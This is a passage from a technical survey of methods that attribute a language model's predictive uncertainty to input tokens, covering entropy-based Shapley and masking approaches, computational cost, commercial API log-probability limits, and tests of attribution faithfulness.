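Their evidence on text is thin. They applied the method to a BERT model that classified film reviews and showed two uncertain predictions. In one, the method highlighted "This is not Great Cinema but I was most entertained" as the source of uncertainty, which is plausible but only an illustration. A test on four standard numerical datasets is more informative. The researchers added noise to one feature, and the method attributed the extra entropy to that feature.

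### Answers with several parts

Output tokens can also depend on one another. *A Hierarchy of Entropy-Shapley Games for Multivariate Predictive Uncertainty*, from September 2026, extends the average-entropy payoff to predictions with several ordered parts, such as a forecast for each hour of the day. It defines three games. The marginal game scores each part separately, the sequential game scores each part given the earlier ones, and the joint game scores the whole output.

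The same distinction applies to entropy shifts. Suppose the prompt is "Two coins landed the same way. How did each land?" and the answer is two words. Hiding "the same way" has these effects:

| Entropy measured | Phrase visible | Phrase hidden | Entropy shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| First word | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Second word, without knowing the first | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Second word, given the first | 0 bits | 1 bit | 1 bit |
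| Whole answer | 1 bit | 2 bits | 1 bit |

The phrase links the two coins without making either more predictable, so its marginal scores are zero. The sequential scores include the bit that the marginal scores leave out, and they add up to the joint score by Shannon's rule for successive choices. The difference between the summed marginal scores and the joint score measures how much a feature changes the dependence between parts of the output.

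The fixed-answer procedure for language models already works sequentially, so it would give "the same way" a score of 1 bit at the second word.

The researchers used artificial forecasts to confirm that the marginal game misses correlation between time steps. A feature that controlled only this correlation scored exactly zero in the marginal game but had the largest negative score in the sequential game. They also compared Chronos, a general-purpose forecasting model, with DeepAR, an older type of model. The two forecast electricity use about equally well, but dependence between time steps made up a much larger share of the attribution in Chronos. Two ways of estimating that share disagreed substantially for Chronos, so its exact size is uncertain.

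They didn't test language models. They chose the average-entropy payoff partly because most forecasting models can't make predictions from an arbitrary subset of their inputs. Models trained to fill in masked text can at least approximate such predictions, so the payoff from the coin examples may be more practical for these models.

### Clarifying phrases instead of hiding them

ShaQ, the method that Lee and colleagues published in May 2026, applies Shapley values to ambiguity. Its players are ambiguous phrases, and a phrase joins the game when someone clarifies it. The procedure has five steps:

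1. A language model marks the ambiguous phrases in a question.
2. A language model writes up to three possible readings of each phrase.
3. For every combination of readings, a language model answers the question five times.
4. A language model groups all the answers by meaning. It does this once for the whole pool, so that the entropies are comparable.
5. The researchers calculate how far clarifying each set of phrases lowers the expected entropy, and from this each phrase's Shapley value.

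Clarification should never raise the expected entropy, but sampling new answers for each set of phrases could make it appear to by chance. ShaQ prevents this by sampling answers only to fully clarified questions. It finds the distribution for a partly clarified question by averaging over the readings of the remaining phrases. The entropy of an average is never lower than the average of the entropies, so every phrase's contribution is zero or more.

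With this guarantee, ShaQ measures uncertainty in an average over the generated readings rather than in the model's own answers to the original question. Suppose a model treats "the bank" as a financial institution and confidently answers that the man went to make a deposit. If the other reading would give the opposite answer, ShaQ still finds 1 bit of uncertainty. This helps detect ambiguity that the model's own answers don't reflect, but it doesn't explain the model's actual confidence.

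ShaQ also generates the readings of each phrase independently, so it may combine readings that are unlikely to occur together. For example, it may interpret "the man in the suit" as a bank robber and "the bank" as a riverbank. Lee and colleagues suggest filtering out such combinations in future work.

The experiment tested whether the total score separates ambiguous inputs from clear ones on two datasets. AmbigQA contains factual questions, and AmbiEnt contains sentence pairs for which the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from the other. The figures are AUROC percentages, meaning the chance that a random ambiguous input scores higher than a random clear one, so guessing gives 50.

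| Method | AmbigQA (GPT-4) | AmbiEnt (GPT-5.4 mini) | AmbiEnt, two or more marked phrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| ShaQ | 65.77 | 77.68 | 80.05 |
| Leave-one-out over phrases | 50.43 | 49.04 | 49.11 |
| Clarifying the question as a whole | 60.66 | 55.40 | 53.40 |
| Semantic entropy | 57.16 | 57.56 | 57.07 |

ShaQ's lead on AmbigQA depended on which model answered the questions. With GPT-5.4 mini, ShaQ scored 63.60, lower than the 64.61 from clarifying the question as a whole.

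Leave-one-out performed poorly, but some of ShaQ's advantage over it may come from ShaQ's averaging step rather than from Shapley values. If a question has only one ambiguous phrase, the two formulas are identical, so any difference on such questions must come from how the researchers estimated the entropies. Lee and colleagues describe estimating leave-one-out by sampling answers to partly clarified inputs. Running leave-one-out on the same averaged distributions as ShaQ would separate the effect of the formula from that of the averaging.

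The benchmarks also have no labels for individual phrases, so these figures don't show whether ShaQ identifies the right one. A simulation gives some indirect evidence. A language model rewrote ambiguous AmbigQA questions using the scores from each method. With ShaQ's phrase scores, it changed 5.5 words on average and entropy fell by 0.039. With semantic entropy, the next best method, it changed 6.5 words and entropy fell by 0.033. ShaQ's scores led to smaller edits, but the difference in entropy is tiny.

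### Learning which tokens to hide

A different way to deal with interacting tokens is to search for the best set to hide. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Detect Before You Disambiguate*, do this with entropy. (They are a different team from Chen, Du and Ji, who studied uncertain words in film reviews.) They adapted DiffMask, the 2020 method that learns a replacement vector for hidden tokens. Each token i gets a number mᵢ between 0, fully visible, and 1, fully masked. The search looks for the mask

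m* = argmax over m of |H(masked input) − H(full input)| − λ Σ mᵢ

The first term rewards any large change in entropy, up or down. The second penalizes each masked token, which keeps the set small. Chen and colleagues set λ to 0.5 and ran 30 optimization steps per question.

In the coin prompts, with entropy in bits and a smaller λ of 0.2, the objective has these values:

| Words hidden | Repeated answer | Matching coins |
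|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| One | −0.2 | 0.8 |
| Both | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The best mask for the repeated answer hides both copies of "heads", which leave-one-out would miss. For the matching coins, the best mask hides only "heads" or only "tails", and the choice is arbitrary. A learned mask can therefore identify redundant tokens but may identify only one of a synergistic pair.

A search may also miss the redundant pair. If it starts from the full prompt and moves in small steps, it may leave both copies visible, because hiding one alone only adds to the penalty. With λ at 0.5, hiding both would gain 1 bit but add 1 to the penalty, so it would score the same as hiding nothing.

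Chen and colleagues used these masks to help detect ambiguous questions. They object to methods that have a language model rewrite the question, because a model's paraphrase of an ambiguous question tends to keep only one reading. In a test on questions about images, replacing their small word changes with paraphrases lowered the AUROC from 0.708 to 0.637. The objection applies less to ShaQ, which asks for several conflicting readings but still depends on a language model to detect the ambiguity.

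The paper's own method uses the entropy mask only to pick the three highest-ranked words in a question, then replaces each with up to four synonyms. It pools the answers to the original and altered questions and measures how much they disagree. The ambiguity score comes from this disagreement, so the results don't directly test whether the mask found the tokens behind the model's uncertainty.

The text experiments used Qwen3-4B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-27B on two sets of questions, 200 from conversations about a passage and 500 from AmbigQA, with a Wikipedia passage attached to each. The image experiments used related models that can process images, on two sets of 720 questions. Averaged over the four datasets, the method's AUROC was between 0.613 and 0.629, compared with 0.570 to 0.588 for the best existing method on each group of models.

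On the text datasets, the entropy mask and two other ways of choosing words scored within about 0.02 AUROC of each other. One of the alternatives used gradients, and the other used the logit lens, which reads a model's provisional predictions from its intermediate layers. Gradients were slightly more consistent. Choosing words carefully may not matter much for this task. A version that applied fixed rules without ranking the words, such as swapping synonyms or adding a short opening phrase, had a higher average AUROC for two of the three groups of models.

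## Computing cost and access to the model

Each score takes at least one run of the model, and the remedies for strange inputs and redundant tokens take many more. The table gives the number of runs needed to score a prompt of n tokens for one prediction. A forward run turns the input into predictions, and a backward run works back through the network to calculate derivatives. The last row uses GPT-2's vocabulary of V = 50,257 tokens.

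| Method | Runs for n tokens | Runs for n = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 1 forward | 1 |
| Gradient | 1 forward and 1 backward | 2 |
| Leave-one-out | n + 1 | 1,001 |
| Leave-one-out, 20 sampled replacements per token | 20n + 1 | 20,001 |
| Shapley values, estimated from 100 random orders | about 100n | about 100,000 |
| Leave-one-out, plus every pair of tokens | 1 + n + n(n − 1)/2 | 500,501 |
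| Averaging over every possible replacement | about nV | about 50 million |

A cutoff like the one in input marginalization, which left 791 candidates per gap, would reduce averaging from 50 million runs to about 791,000, still almost 800 times as many as using a mask symbol. The learned masks of Chen, Liu and colleagues scale better because each of their 30 optimization steps takes roughly one forward and one backward run regardless of the prompt's length, although a longer prompt may need more steps.

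A longer answer doesn't require more runs. Once the answer is fixed, an autoregressive model predicts all of its positions in the same run, so 1,001 runs are also enough for a 100-token answer, with about 1,100 input tokens per run instead of 1,000.

### Reusing earlier computations

Because an autoregressive model reads only from left to right, hiding token 600 can't change anything the model computed for the first 599 tokens. Software can store those results and restart at position 600. If a mask symbol or another token takes the place of token i, the model has to recompute n − i + 1 positions. Over all the tokens, this adds up to

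n + (n − 1) + … + 1 = n(n + 1)/2

which is 500,500 for a prompt of 1,000 tokens. The full run adds another 1,000, for a total of 501,500 token computations. Without reuse, 1,001 runs of 1,000 tokens each would take 1,001,000.

The saving in time may be less than half, because the model recomputes late positions most often, and these have more earlier tokens to attend to. Attention accounts for most of the computation in very long prompts, and for a prompt of n tokens its total falls from about n³/2 to n³/3, a saving of a third.

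The saving also depends on which tokens need scores. For the same prompt, reuse cuts the work of scoring only the last 50 tokens from 51,000 token computations to 2,275. It saves little when only the first 50 need scores, which still takes 49,775, because nearly all of the prompt comes after them and has to be recomputed.

Masked language models can't reuse computations in this way. Every position reads every other position, so hiding one token changes them all. However, there is a different saving for anyone who wants the full grid of scores. When tokens i and j are both hidden, the model makes a prediction at each of the two positions, so one run gives the doubly masked entropy for both s(i → j) and s(j → i). The grid then takes

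n + n(n − 1)/2

runs, or 210 for a sentence of 20 tokens. Treating the two directions separately would take 400. An autoregressive model needs only the usual n + 1 runs to measure the effect of every token on all later positions, because each run produces a prediction at every position.

### Batches, words and sentences

Hardware can process many altered prompts at the same time, so 1,001 runs take 16 rounds in batches of 64. Batching usually shortens the wait considerably, but it needs more memory and doesn't reduce the amount of computation. It can also change the last digits of the results, because processors may add the same numbers in a different order. It is safest to run the full prompt at the same batch size as the altered ones and to ignore tiny shifts.

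Another option is to score words or sentences before tokens. Leap, an AI interpretability company, built this into PIZZA, an open-source tool for scoring the prompts of any language model. PIZZA runs about 25% faster when it hides whole words rather than tokens. A second mode, hierarchical perturbation, first hides large overlapping chunks, then splits the chunks that score above a threshold and repeats.

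Suppose a prompt of 1,000 tokens has 50 sentences of 20 tokens each, and five sentences pass the threshold. Scoring the sentences and then the tokens in those five takes 1 + 50 + 100 = 151 runs. If almost every token matters and the threshold is too low, the search takes more runs than leave-one-out, and Leap estimates that it could take 4n or more. Leap had not benchmarked the method, since the method's speed depends on how many tokens matter, which isn't known in advance.

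The search can miss important tokens. A sentence may have an entropy shift near zero because one word raises the entropy as much as another lowers it, and the search then drops both words. Using KL divergence instead makes this less likely. With either measure, the search also drops two sentences that repeat the same information, because each scores zero when masked alone.

### Splitting one run into contributions

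Oh and Schuler (2023), in *Token-wise Decomposition of Autoregressive Language Model Hidden States for Analyzing Model Predictions*, avoid repeated runs altogether. They divide the logits at the target position, z, into one contribution from each input token and a remainder, b, that comes from constants built into the network:

z = z′₁ + z′₂ + … + z′ₙ + b

To remove token k, they subtract its contribution and convert the result into probabilities:

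q = softmax(z − z′ₖ)

To find the contributions, they keep a separate vector for each input token at every later position, all the way through the network. This works because most of a transformer's operations can be applied to each part separately once certain quantities are fixed:

- Attention adds up vectors from different positions using a set of weights. With the weights fixed, each token's vectors can be added up on their own.
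- Each layer rescales its input by dividing by a number calculated from the whole vector. Every part is divided by that same number.
- Each layer also contains a feed-forward network, which applies a curved function to its input. Oh and Schuler replace the curve with the straight line that touches it at the actual input. The slope applies to every part, and the constant goes into the remainder.

The contributions add up exactly to the original logits, but subtracting a token's contribution only approximates hiding the token, because running the model without it would change the attention weights, the rescaling and the slopes. The method is in effect the zero-vector rule with those quantities held fixed.

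Subtracting a token's contribution from a unit's output can give a different result from setting the token's input to zero. Suppose a unit outputs a + b − 1.5 when that is positive and zero otherwise, and that one token sets a to 1 and another sets b to 1. The output is 0.5. Subtracting the first token's contribution of 1 gives −0.5, which the unit can never produce, whereas setting a to zero and recomputing gives 0.

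Oh and Schuler used q to calculate log-probability drops. Its entropy would give an entropy shift directly, but they didn't try this.

The single run also takes a lot of computation. Position 1 needs one token's vector, position 2 needs two, and so on, plus a remainder at each position. For 1,000 tokens, that makes 501,500 vectors in every layer, exactly the number of token computations in leave-one-out with reuse. The method therefore saves little arithmetic compared with actually hiding each token. Oh and Schuler acknowledge that it takes more computing resources than a normal run, since standard software is highly optimized for undivided matrix multiplication.

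This method has the advantages that the model never receives a strange input and that removing several tokens together needs no further runs. Testing all 499,500 pairs of tokens in a 1,000-token prompt would take only subtractions and softmaxes. But because everything is frozen, the results can't show whether one token would have taken over another's role in its absence, as happens with redundant tokens.

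Oh and Schuler applied the method to a 125-million-parameter version of OPT, an open model from 2022. The strongest predictor of an earlier word's influence was how often it occurs together with the predicted word, as with "wedding" and "groom". Grammatical links came next, and whether the two words referred to the same thing mattered much less. The most influential word was an earlier mention of the same person or thing in 38% of cases, compared with 29% for a simple baseline. This figure rose to 61% for singular names, which texts often repeat word for word, but fell to 27% for personal pronouns, below the baseline's 37%. Oh and Schuler compared their scores with attention weights and gradients, but not with the effect of hiding the tokens, so the size of the approximation error is unknown.

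### What commercial interfaces return

Calculating entropy requires the full predicted distribution. Anyone who runs an open model can read it, but companies that sell access to closed models return at most a short list of probabilities.

OpenAI returns log-probabilities for at most 20 tokens at each position, and sometimes fewer than the user requested, according to *Create chat completion*. *Using GPT-6* adds that users can request them only if they set the model's reasoning effort to "none". GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Terra allow that setting, while GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol don't. Relevance scores for the first three therefore describe how they answer without reasoning first, when they may rely on different parts of the prompt than they would after reasoning.

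Anthropic's interface for software written for OpenAI's models ignores requests for log-probabilities and leaves that part of the response empty, according to Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility*.

Google has reduced access to log-probabilities in its newer Gemini models. Dong (2025), in *Unlock Gemini’s reasoning*, announced log-probabilities for Gemini on Vertex AI, Google's cloud platform, in July 2025. In *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, a user reported that log-probabilities had worked with preview versions of Gemini 3 and 3.1 Pro and then stopped. J_Kvt, in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, asked on Google's developer forum whether their absence was a bug. The reply was that the models were working as intended and that log-probabilities "are no longer returned for 3.X models". They still worked with the older Gemini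 2.5 Flash.

Even where OpenAI's interface provides log-probabilities, it does so only for tokens the model generates. This rules out the fixed-answer procedure, so only the first token of each answer is always comparable.

Price is a smaller obstacle. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) lists GPT-6 Sol at $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. Leave-one-out on a 1,000-token prompt, with one output token per run, would cost about $2.01 with GPT-6 Sol and about 10 cents with GPT-6 Luna. OpenAI charges a tenth of the normal input price for text it has stored from an earlier request, so perfect reuse would lower the GPT-6 Sol cost to about $1.10, before any charge for storing the text.

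### Entropy from a partial list

A list of the top k tokens limits how large or small the full entropy can be. Let p_k be the lowest probability on the list and r the total probability of all the tokens that aren't on it. The part of the entropy that comes from those tokens is between

r log₂(1/p_k) and r log₂((V − k)/r)

The lower limit holds because no unlisted token can be more likely than the last one on the list, so each contributes at least log₂(1/p_k) bits per unit of probability. The upper limit is the entropy if r is split equally among all V − k unlisted tokens.

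Suppose the top 20 tokens have 95% of the probability and the twentieth has 0.2%. With GPT-2's vocabulary, the missing entropy is between

0.05 × log₂(500) = 0.45 bits

and

0.05 × log₂(50,237/0.05) = 1.00 bits

A larger vocabulary makes little difference. With 200,000 tokens, the upper limit is 1.10 bits.

An entropy shift is the difference between the entropies of two runs, so uncertainty in either run affects it. If both runs have the limits above, the missing tokens could change the shift by up to 0.55 bits in either direction. A shift of 0.3 bits calculated from only the listed tokens might therefore have the wrong sign.

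The limits are widest for the tokens that matter most, because hiding them spreads probability beyond the list. Suppose that, after hiding a token, the top 20 have only 60% of the probability and the twentieth has 1%. The unlisted tokens then contribute between 2.66 and 6.78 bits of entropy, which is 1.7 to 6.3 bits more than they contribute with the full prompt above. The hidden token clearly matters, but it would be hard to rank it against others like it.

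A researcher can calculate an exact entropy from a partial list of probabilities if the question has a few possible answers and all of them are on the list in every run. The researcher rescales the probabilities of those answers to add up to 1 and calculates the entropy over them alone. This also removes any uncertainty about wording, but it hides cases where probability shifts towards an answer outside the set.

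The other option is to use the log-probability drop, which needs only one token's probability in each run. If that token falls off the list, the lowest listed probability still gives a lower bound on the drop. For example, if an answer falls from 90% to below a twentieth-place probability of 0.2%, the drop is at least log₂(0.9/0.002) = 8.8 bits.

### Sampling answers instead

When an interface returns no probabilities, a researcher can still ask the same question many times and study the spread of the answers. *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models* introduces a method of this kind, Distribution-Based Sensitivity Analysis:

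1. Sample 40 answers to the original prompt.
2. Replace one word with a near-synonym and sample 40 more. In the experiments, GPT-4 supplied the synonyms.
3. Convert every answer into an embedding, a vector that represents its meaning.
4. Calculate how far apart the two groups of answers are.
5. Repeat for other synonyms and for every other word, and average the results for each word.

The distance in step 4 is called the energy distance:

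E = 2A − B − C

A is the average distance between an answer to the original prompt and an answer to the altered one. B is the average distance between two answers to the original prompt, and C is the average distance between two answers to the altered prompt. Subtracting B and C removes the variation that comes from sampling. The researchers then shuffle the answers between the two groups 500 times and count how often the shuffled groups give a distance as large as the real one.

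This score measures sensitivity to wording, not reliance on a word. If a prompt says a shop is "closed", replacing the word with "shut" should leave the answers almost the same, even though they depend on that word. Like KL divergence, the score has no sign, so it doesn't show whether a word made the model more or less certain. The difference C − B might show this, because it measures how much more varied the answers became, but the researchers didn't use it that way.

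The researchers' evidence is mostly illustrative. In a medical example, none of the five highest-scoring words had a statistically significant effect. They also compared word rankings from seven models, and the correlation between any two was at most 0.44. For GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 it was 0.14. The researchers attribute this to differences between the models, but sampling noise could also explain it. Comparing repeated runs of one model would help distinguish the two explanations. Either way, the result gives little support for using an open model's word scores in place of a closed model's.

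Estimating entropy itself from samples takes far more than 40 answers. In the France prompt, hiding "The" raised the entropy by 0.09 bits. With 40 one-word answers per prompt, the standard error of that shift would be about 0.3 bits, more than three times the shift. Reducing the error to half the shift would take about 2,000 answers per prompt. The entropy measured from 40 answers also can't exceed log₂ 40 ≈ 5.3 bits.

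Even with 40 answers for each version of the prompt, a researcher would need 40,040 answers for a prompt of 1,000 different words with one synonym each. If each answer reached the experiments' 256-token limit, the output alone would cost about $100 with GPT-6 Sol, roughly 50 times the total cost of leave-one-out.

PIZZA needs less computation because it generates only one answer per altered prompt. It removes or replaces each word or token, then measures the change in the answer's probability or, using embeddings, in its meaning. In Leap's example, Mary puts an apple in a box labelled "pencils", and GPT-3.5 has to say in one word what John, who comes in afterwards, thinks is in the box. The model answered incorrectly. "Apple" scored 0.36 and the tokens of "pencils" only 0.09 each, while those of "Answer in 1 word" scored between 0.14 and 0.31. When Leap changed that instruction, the answer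 improved. Changing the prompt was a useful test of the explanation, but this is only one case.

Only the embedding option is available for models that return no probabilities, and with one answer per prompt, random variation can look like an effect of hiding part of the prompt. Researchers used to reduce this variation by lowering the temperature, which controls how random the choice of each token is. OpenAI doesn't allow this for GPT-6 Astra, and Anthropic rejects values below the default of 1 for Claude 4.7 and later models. PIZZA also splits prompts with GPT-2's tokenizer because it can't access those of closed models, so the pieces it hides may not match the model's tokens. Hiding whole words largely avoids this problem.

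## Testing whether the scores are faithful

Researchers test relevance scores indirectly because nobody can look up which tokens a model relied on. In most tests, they hide the tokens that a method ranked highest and measure how much worse the prediction gets.

### Removing the top tokens, or keeping only those

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, proposed two measures for models that sort texts into classes. Let m(x) be the probability of the class the model predicts for the full text x, and let r be the tokens that an explanation marks as important:

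comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x without r)

sufficiency = m(x) − m(r alone)

Faithful scores should give high comprehensiveness, because removing the tokens a prediction depended on should greatly weaken it. They should also give low sufficiency, because those tokens alone should be enough to support the prediction.

When a method scores every token, evaluators must choose how many count as important. DeYoung and colleagues used the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% and averaged the results, calling the average the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC). They also scored randomly chosen tokens for comparison. On film reviews, random tokens scored 0.058 for comprehensiveness and 0.330 for sufficiency. LIME, which fits a simple model to the predictions for many altered inputs, scored 0.187 for comprehensiveness and 0.093 for sufficiency.

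### A worked AOPC calculation

Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024), in *Normalized AOPC*, use very small models to show how AOPC behaves. Each x below is 1 if a token is visible and 0 if it is hidden:

model A = 0.2x₁ + 0.3x₂ + 0.1x₃ + 0.4x₄

model B = 0.1x₂ + 0.7x₃ + 0.2x₄

Both models output 1 for the full input, and their coefficients are the true relevance scores. The test hides the tokens one by one, from the highest score to the lowest, and averages the resulting drops in output.

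| Tokens hidden | Fall in model A | Fall in model B |
|---|---|---|
| Top one | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| Top two | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| Top three | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| All four | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| AOPC (average) | 0.75 | 0.90 |

The ranking is perfect in both cases, but it scores lower for model A because that model spreads its reliance over more tokens. Redundancy between tokens lowers the highest possible score further. Suppose a model outputs 0.7 if either of two tokens is visible, plus 0.3 if either of two others is. No ranking can score above 0.6, because hiding the first token of a pair changes nothing. If both tokens of a pair must be visible for the pair to add to the output, the highest possible score is 0.925.

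The best possible AOPC varies just as much between real models. On one dataset, it averaged 0.3 for one model and 0.8 for another, so a score of 0.25 could be nearly perfect for the first model and quite poor for the second. Edin and colleagues therefore rescale each score between the lowest and highest values possible for that model and text. Finding those limits exactly requires trying every order of removal, so for longer texts they search only the most promising orders. The rescaling can't change which of two methods does better on a single text, since both methods' scores have the same limits, but it can change the averages over many texts.

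### Masking scores in masking tests

If a test deletes only one token, its result is that token's leave-one-out score. Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2021) argue in *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores* that such tests measure how similar two attribution methods are, not how faithful either one is. Hiding several tokens together makes the test less circular because their joint effects then matter, but scores made by masking still have an advantage, which is largest when the test hides tokens the same way the scoring method does.

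Ju and colleagues demonstrated this with a BERT classifier of film reviews and three methods. One was leave-one-out by deletion, and another was input marginalization, which averages over BERT's suggested replacements. The third, HEDGE, scores a piece of text by replacing the other words with the padding symbol. Higher figures are better in all three tests:

| What the test does | Leave-one-out | Input marginalization | HEDGE |
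|---|---|---|---|
| Deletes the top-ranked words | 0.541 | 0.477 | 0.466 |
| Replaces the top-ranked words with BERT's suggestions | 0.378 | 0.391 | 0.324 |
| Replaces unimportant words with padding | 0.935 | 0.928 | 0.978 |

Each method did best on the test that most resembled it. Ju and colleagues conclude that nobody should use such tests to compare methods, but this conclusion is stronger than their results support. Leave-one-out almost tied for first place in the replacement test, and HEDGE came last whenever the test hid important words. It is more meaningful for a method to do well under several removal rules, including ones unlike its own.

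### Entropy scores and the wrong target

Most tests track the probability of a single output, which puts entropy scores at a disadvantage. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026), for example, replaces the vectors of the top-ranked tokens with zeros and measures the probability of the correct next token, then does the same for all the other tokens. This test would favor a leave-one-out score based on the log-probability drop over one based on entropy, because the log-probability drop is computed from the same probability that the test measures.

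In the prompt "The former capital of France is", hiding "former" lowers the entropy by 1.23 bits, so a score based on the absolute change in entropy ranks the word near the top. But hiding it also raises the probability of Paris from 0.40 to 0.90, so its comprehensiveness is −0.50, and the test would treat the correct high ranking as a serious error.

A poor result on the test can also be justified. In the example of the closed shop, "not" has an entropy shift of zero and would rank last, although deleting it lowers the probability of "No" from 0.9 to 0.1. A ranking of the tokens the model relied on should score worse for placing "not" last.

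### What a fair test would change

A test should track the quantity that the scores are meant to explain. For scores meant to explain certainty, that quantity is entropy. If the scores are faithful, hiding the tokens with the largest positive shifts should raise entropy faster than hiding random tokens, and hiding those with the most negative shifts should lower it.

If the scores are meant to show reliance, the test should compare whole distributions. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, use the Hellinger distance:

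h = √(½ Σ (√p(v) − √q(v))²)

This measure is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. It is 0.63 for "not" in the shop example. KL divergence would also work, but it would favour scores based on KL.

Tests should also hide the same amount of text for each method. When the tests that Zhao and Shan introduced with ReAGent keep important tokens, each token stays visible with a probability equal to its score. Scores of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 keep half the tokens on average. Squaring them preserves the ranking but keeps only 36%. Huang and Chan therefore raise each method's scores to a power chosen so that all methods have the same average score. With this correction, no method was consistently best at finding tokens sufficient to preserve the predictions of Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. Entropy shifts would need rescaling to lie between 0 and 1 before these tests, and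 the choice of scale could affect the result.

The test should remove tokens by a different method from the one used to compute the scores, and ideally by several. Even then, a predicted probability may fall because the altered text is unfamiliar rather than because information is missing. To address this, researchers have tried retraining the model, preparing it for masked text, and replacing tokens with plausible ones.

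### Retraining after removal

*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced ROAR, short for Remove And Retrain. A researcher removes the top-ranked features from every example, trains a new model on what remains, and measures how far accuracy falls. The researchers trained five models for each ranking method and each amount removed, to average out chance differences in training.

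The new model has been trained on the altered inputs, but the scores are meant to explain the original model. *GANMEX* (2020) describes ROAR as an indicator of whether a method finds the key features of the dataset. If a review contains both "great" and "superb", the original model might use only "great", while the new model could learn to use "superb". Removing "great" might then leave accuracy unchanged, even though an explanation that marked it as important was correct for the original model.

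If an explanation hides different positions in positive and negative reviews, the retrained model can also learn the label from which positions are hidden. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports a further bias in favour of blurry attributions.

### Making masked text familiar

Madsen, Reddy and Chandar avoid retraining for each explanation in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*. They fine-tune RoBERTa once, leaving half of each training batch intact and masking a random share of each text in the other half, from none to all of it. Performance on unmasked text didn't suffer across 16 classification datasets, and masked inputs were consistently in-distribution, according to a statistical test, only after this training.

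Their faithfulness test then has four steps:

1. Score the tokens and mask the top 10%.
2. Score the remaining tokens again and mask another 10% of the text.
3. Repeat until everything is masked, recording performance each time.
4. Measure the area between this curve and the curve for masking random tokens.

Recalculating the scores helps with repeated information. Once one copy of a word is gone, the other copy can receive the score it deserves.

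The table gives the area for two datasets, in percent, where higher is better. Signed scores, unlike absolute scores, separate tokens that support the label from those that oppose it.

| Method | Film reviews | Synthetic question answering |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out, signed | 51.6 | 40.2 |
| Leave-one-out, absolute | 16.6 | 28.5 |
| Integrated gradients, signed | 31.8 | 40.3 |
| Integrated gradients, absolute | 13.7 | 29.1 |
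| Size of the gradient | 12.2 | 28.5 |

Integrated gradients averages derivatives along a path from an empty input to the real one. Leave-one-out did much better than integrated gradients on film reviews, but the two methods did equally well on the synthetic questions.

Taking absolute values lowered leave-one-out's score on film reviews by about two-thirds. Removing words by signed score takes out those that support the label and leaves the opposing ones, which pushes the model towards the wrong answer, whereas removing them by absolute score takes out both kinds. Absolute entropy shifts would have the same disadvantage, so a low result for them in this test wouldn't prove that they had missed the tokens the model used.

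Madsen, Reddy and Chandar expected masking methods to do well because the model had learned to handle masks. Training the model on masked inputs makes the test more valid, but the test is still just as circular because it uses the same mask symbol as the scores.

The approach has since spread beyond masked classifiers. *F-Fidelity* (2024) uses fine-tuning to reduce the same problem for several types of data. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) built masking into the training of Steerling-8B, an eight-billion-parameter diffusion model that writes text. Its average benchmark performance was within about 10% of similar-sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation. A model like this would let researchers test entropy shifts on generated text using a mask symbol that was part of its training.

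### Replacing tokens with plausible text

Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024), in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, designed a test for autoregressive models. They mask the 10% of tokens that an attribution method ranks highest and have a second language model, the editor, fill the gaps to change the first model's answer. If the answer doesn't change, they mask another 10%, up to half the text. The best attribution method is the one that needs the fewest masked tokens to change the answer.

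They first checked how strange different replacements were to Gemma-2b, a model with two billion parameters. They counted an altered text as strange if the model gave it a lower likelihood than 99% of the original texts. These are the percentages of strange texts when leave-one-out chose the tokens to replace:

| Replacement | Instruction-tuned Gemma | Gemma fine-tuned on film reviews |
|---|---|---|
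| Text from the three editors | 1.3 to 10.9 | 0.9 to 2.0 |
| Deletion | 32.8 | 2.3 |
| Blocked attention | 62.6 | 0.1 |
| Mask symbol | 93.3 | 0.5 |
| Unknown-word symbol | 97.3 | 1.8 |

For the instruction-tuned model, deleting tokens produced fewer strange texts than blocking attention to them, although blocking attention did less damage in Hase and colleagues' tests on classifiers. The figures for the fine-tuned model are low, but this check may have missed strange texts because, as Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh explain, fine-tuning makes a model less sensitive to unusual language.

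When leave-one-out ranked the tokens in film reviews and the smallest editor filled the gaps, the test masked an average of 35.5% of each review before the fine-tuned model's answer flipped or masking reached the 50% limit. The average was 33.5% with a simple gradient method and 44.6% with random tokens. For the instruction-tuned model, leave-one-out did best at 40.8%, compared with 44.8% for random tokens. On news articles, no method consistently beat random choice for that model.

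Leave-one-out replaced tokens with zero vectors, so its results on film reviews show that masking scores can do well even when the test uses a very different replacement. The margins are small, partly because the test stops at 50%. The editor may also change the answer by exploiting a shortcut that the tested model uses. The test still has the wrong target for entropy scores, because the answer can change while the entropy stays the same.

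### Removing tokens in groups

Testing long prompts one token at a time is expensive. Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Evidence*, use a cheaper procedure for models that answer questions about images:

1. Generate one response, including its reasoning, and keep it fixed.
2. Rank the P image and text tokens and divide them into K = min(20, P) groups of about equal size.
3. Hide the groups one after another, starting with the highest-ranked. Blur the selected parts of the image and replace text tokens with padding.
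4. After each step, calculate the geometric mean of the probabilities that the model gives to the tokens of the fixed response.
5. Rescale the results so that the full input scores 1 and the fully hidden input 0, then measure the area under the curve. A smaller area is better.
6. Start again from the fully hidden input and restore the groups in the same order. This time, a larger area is better.

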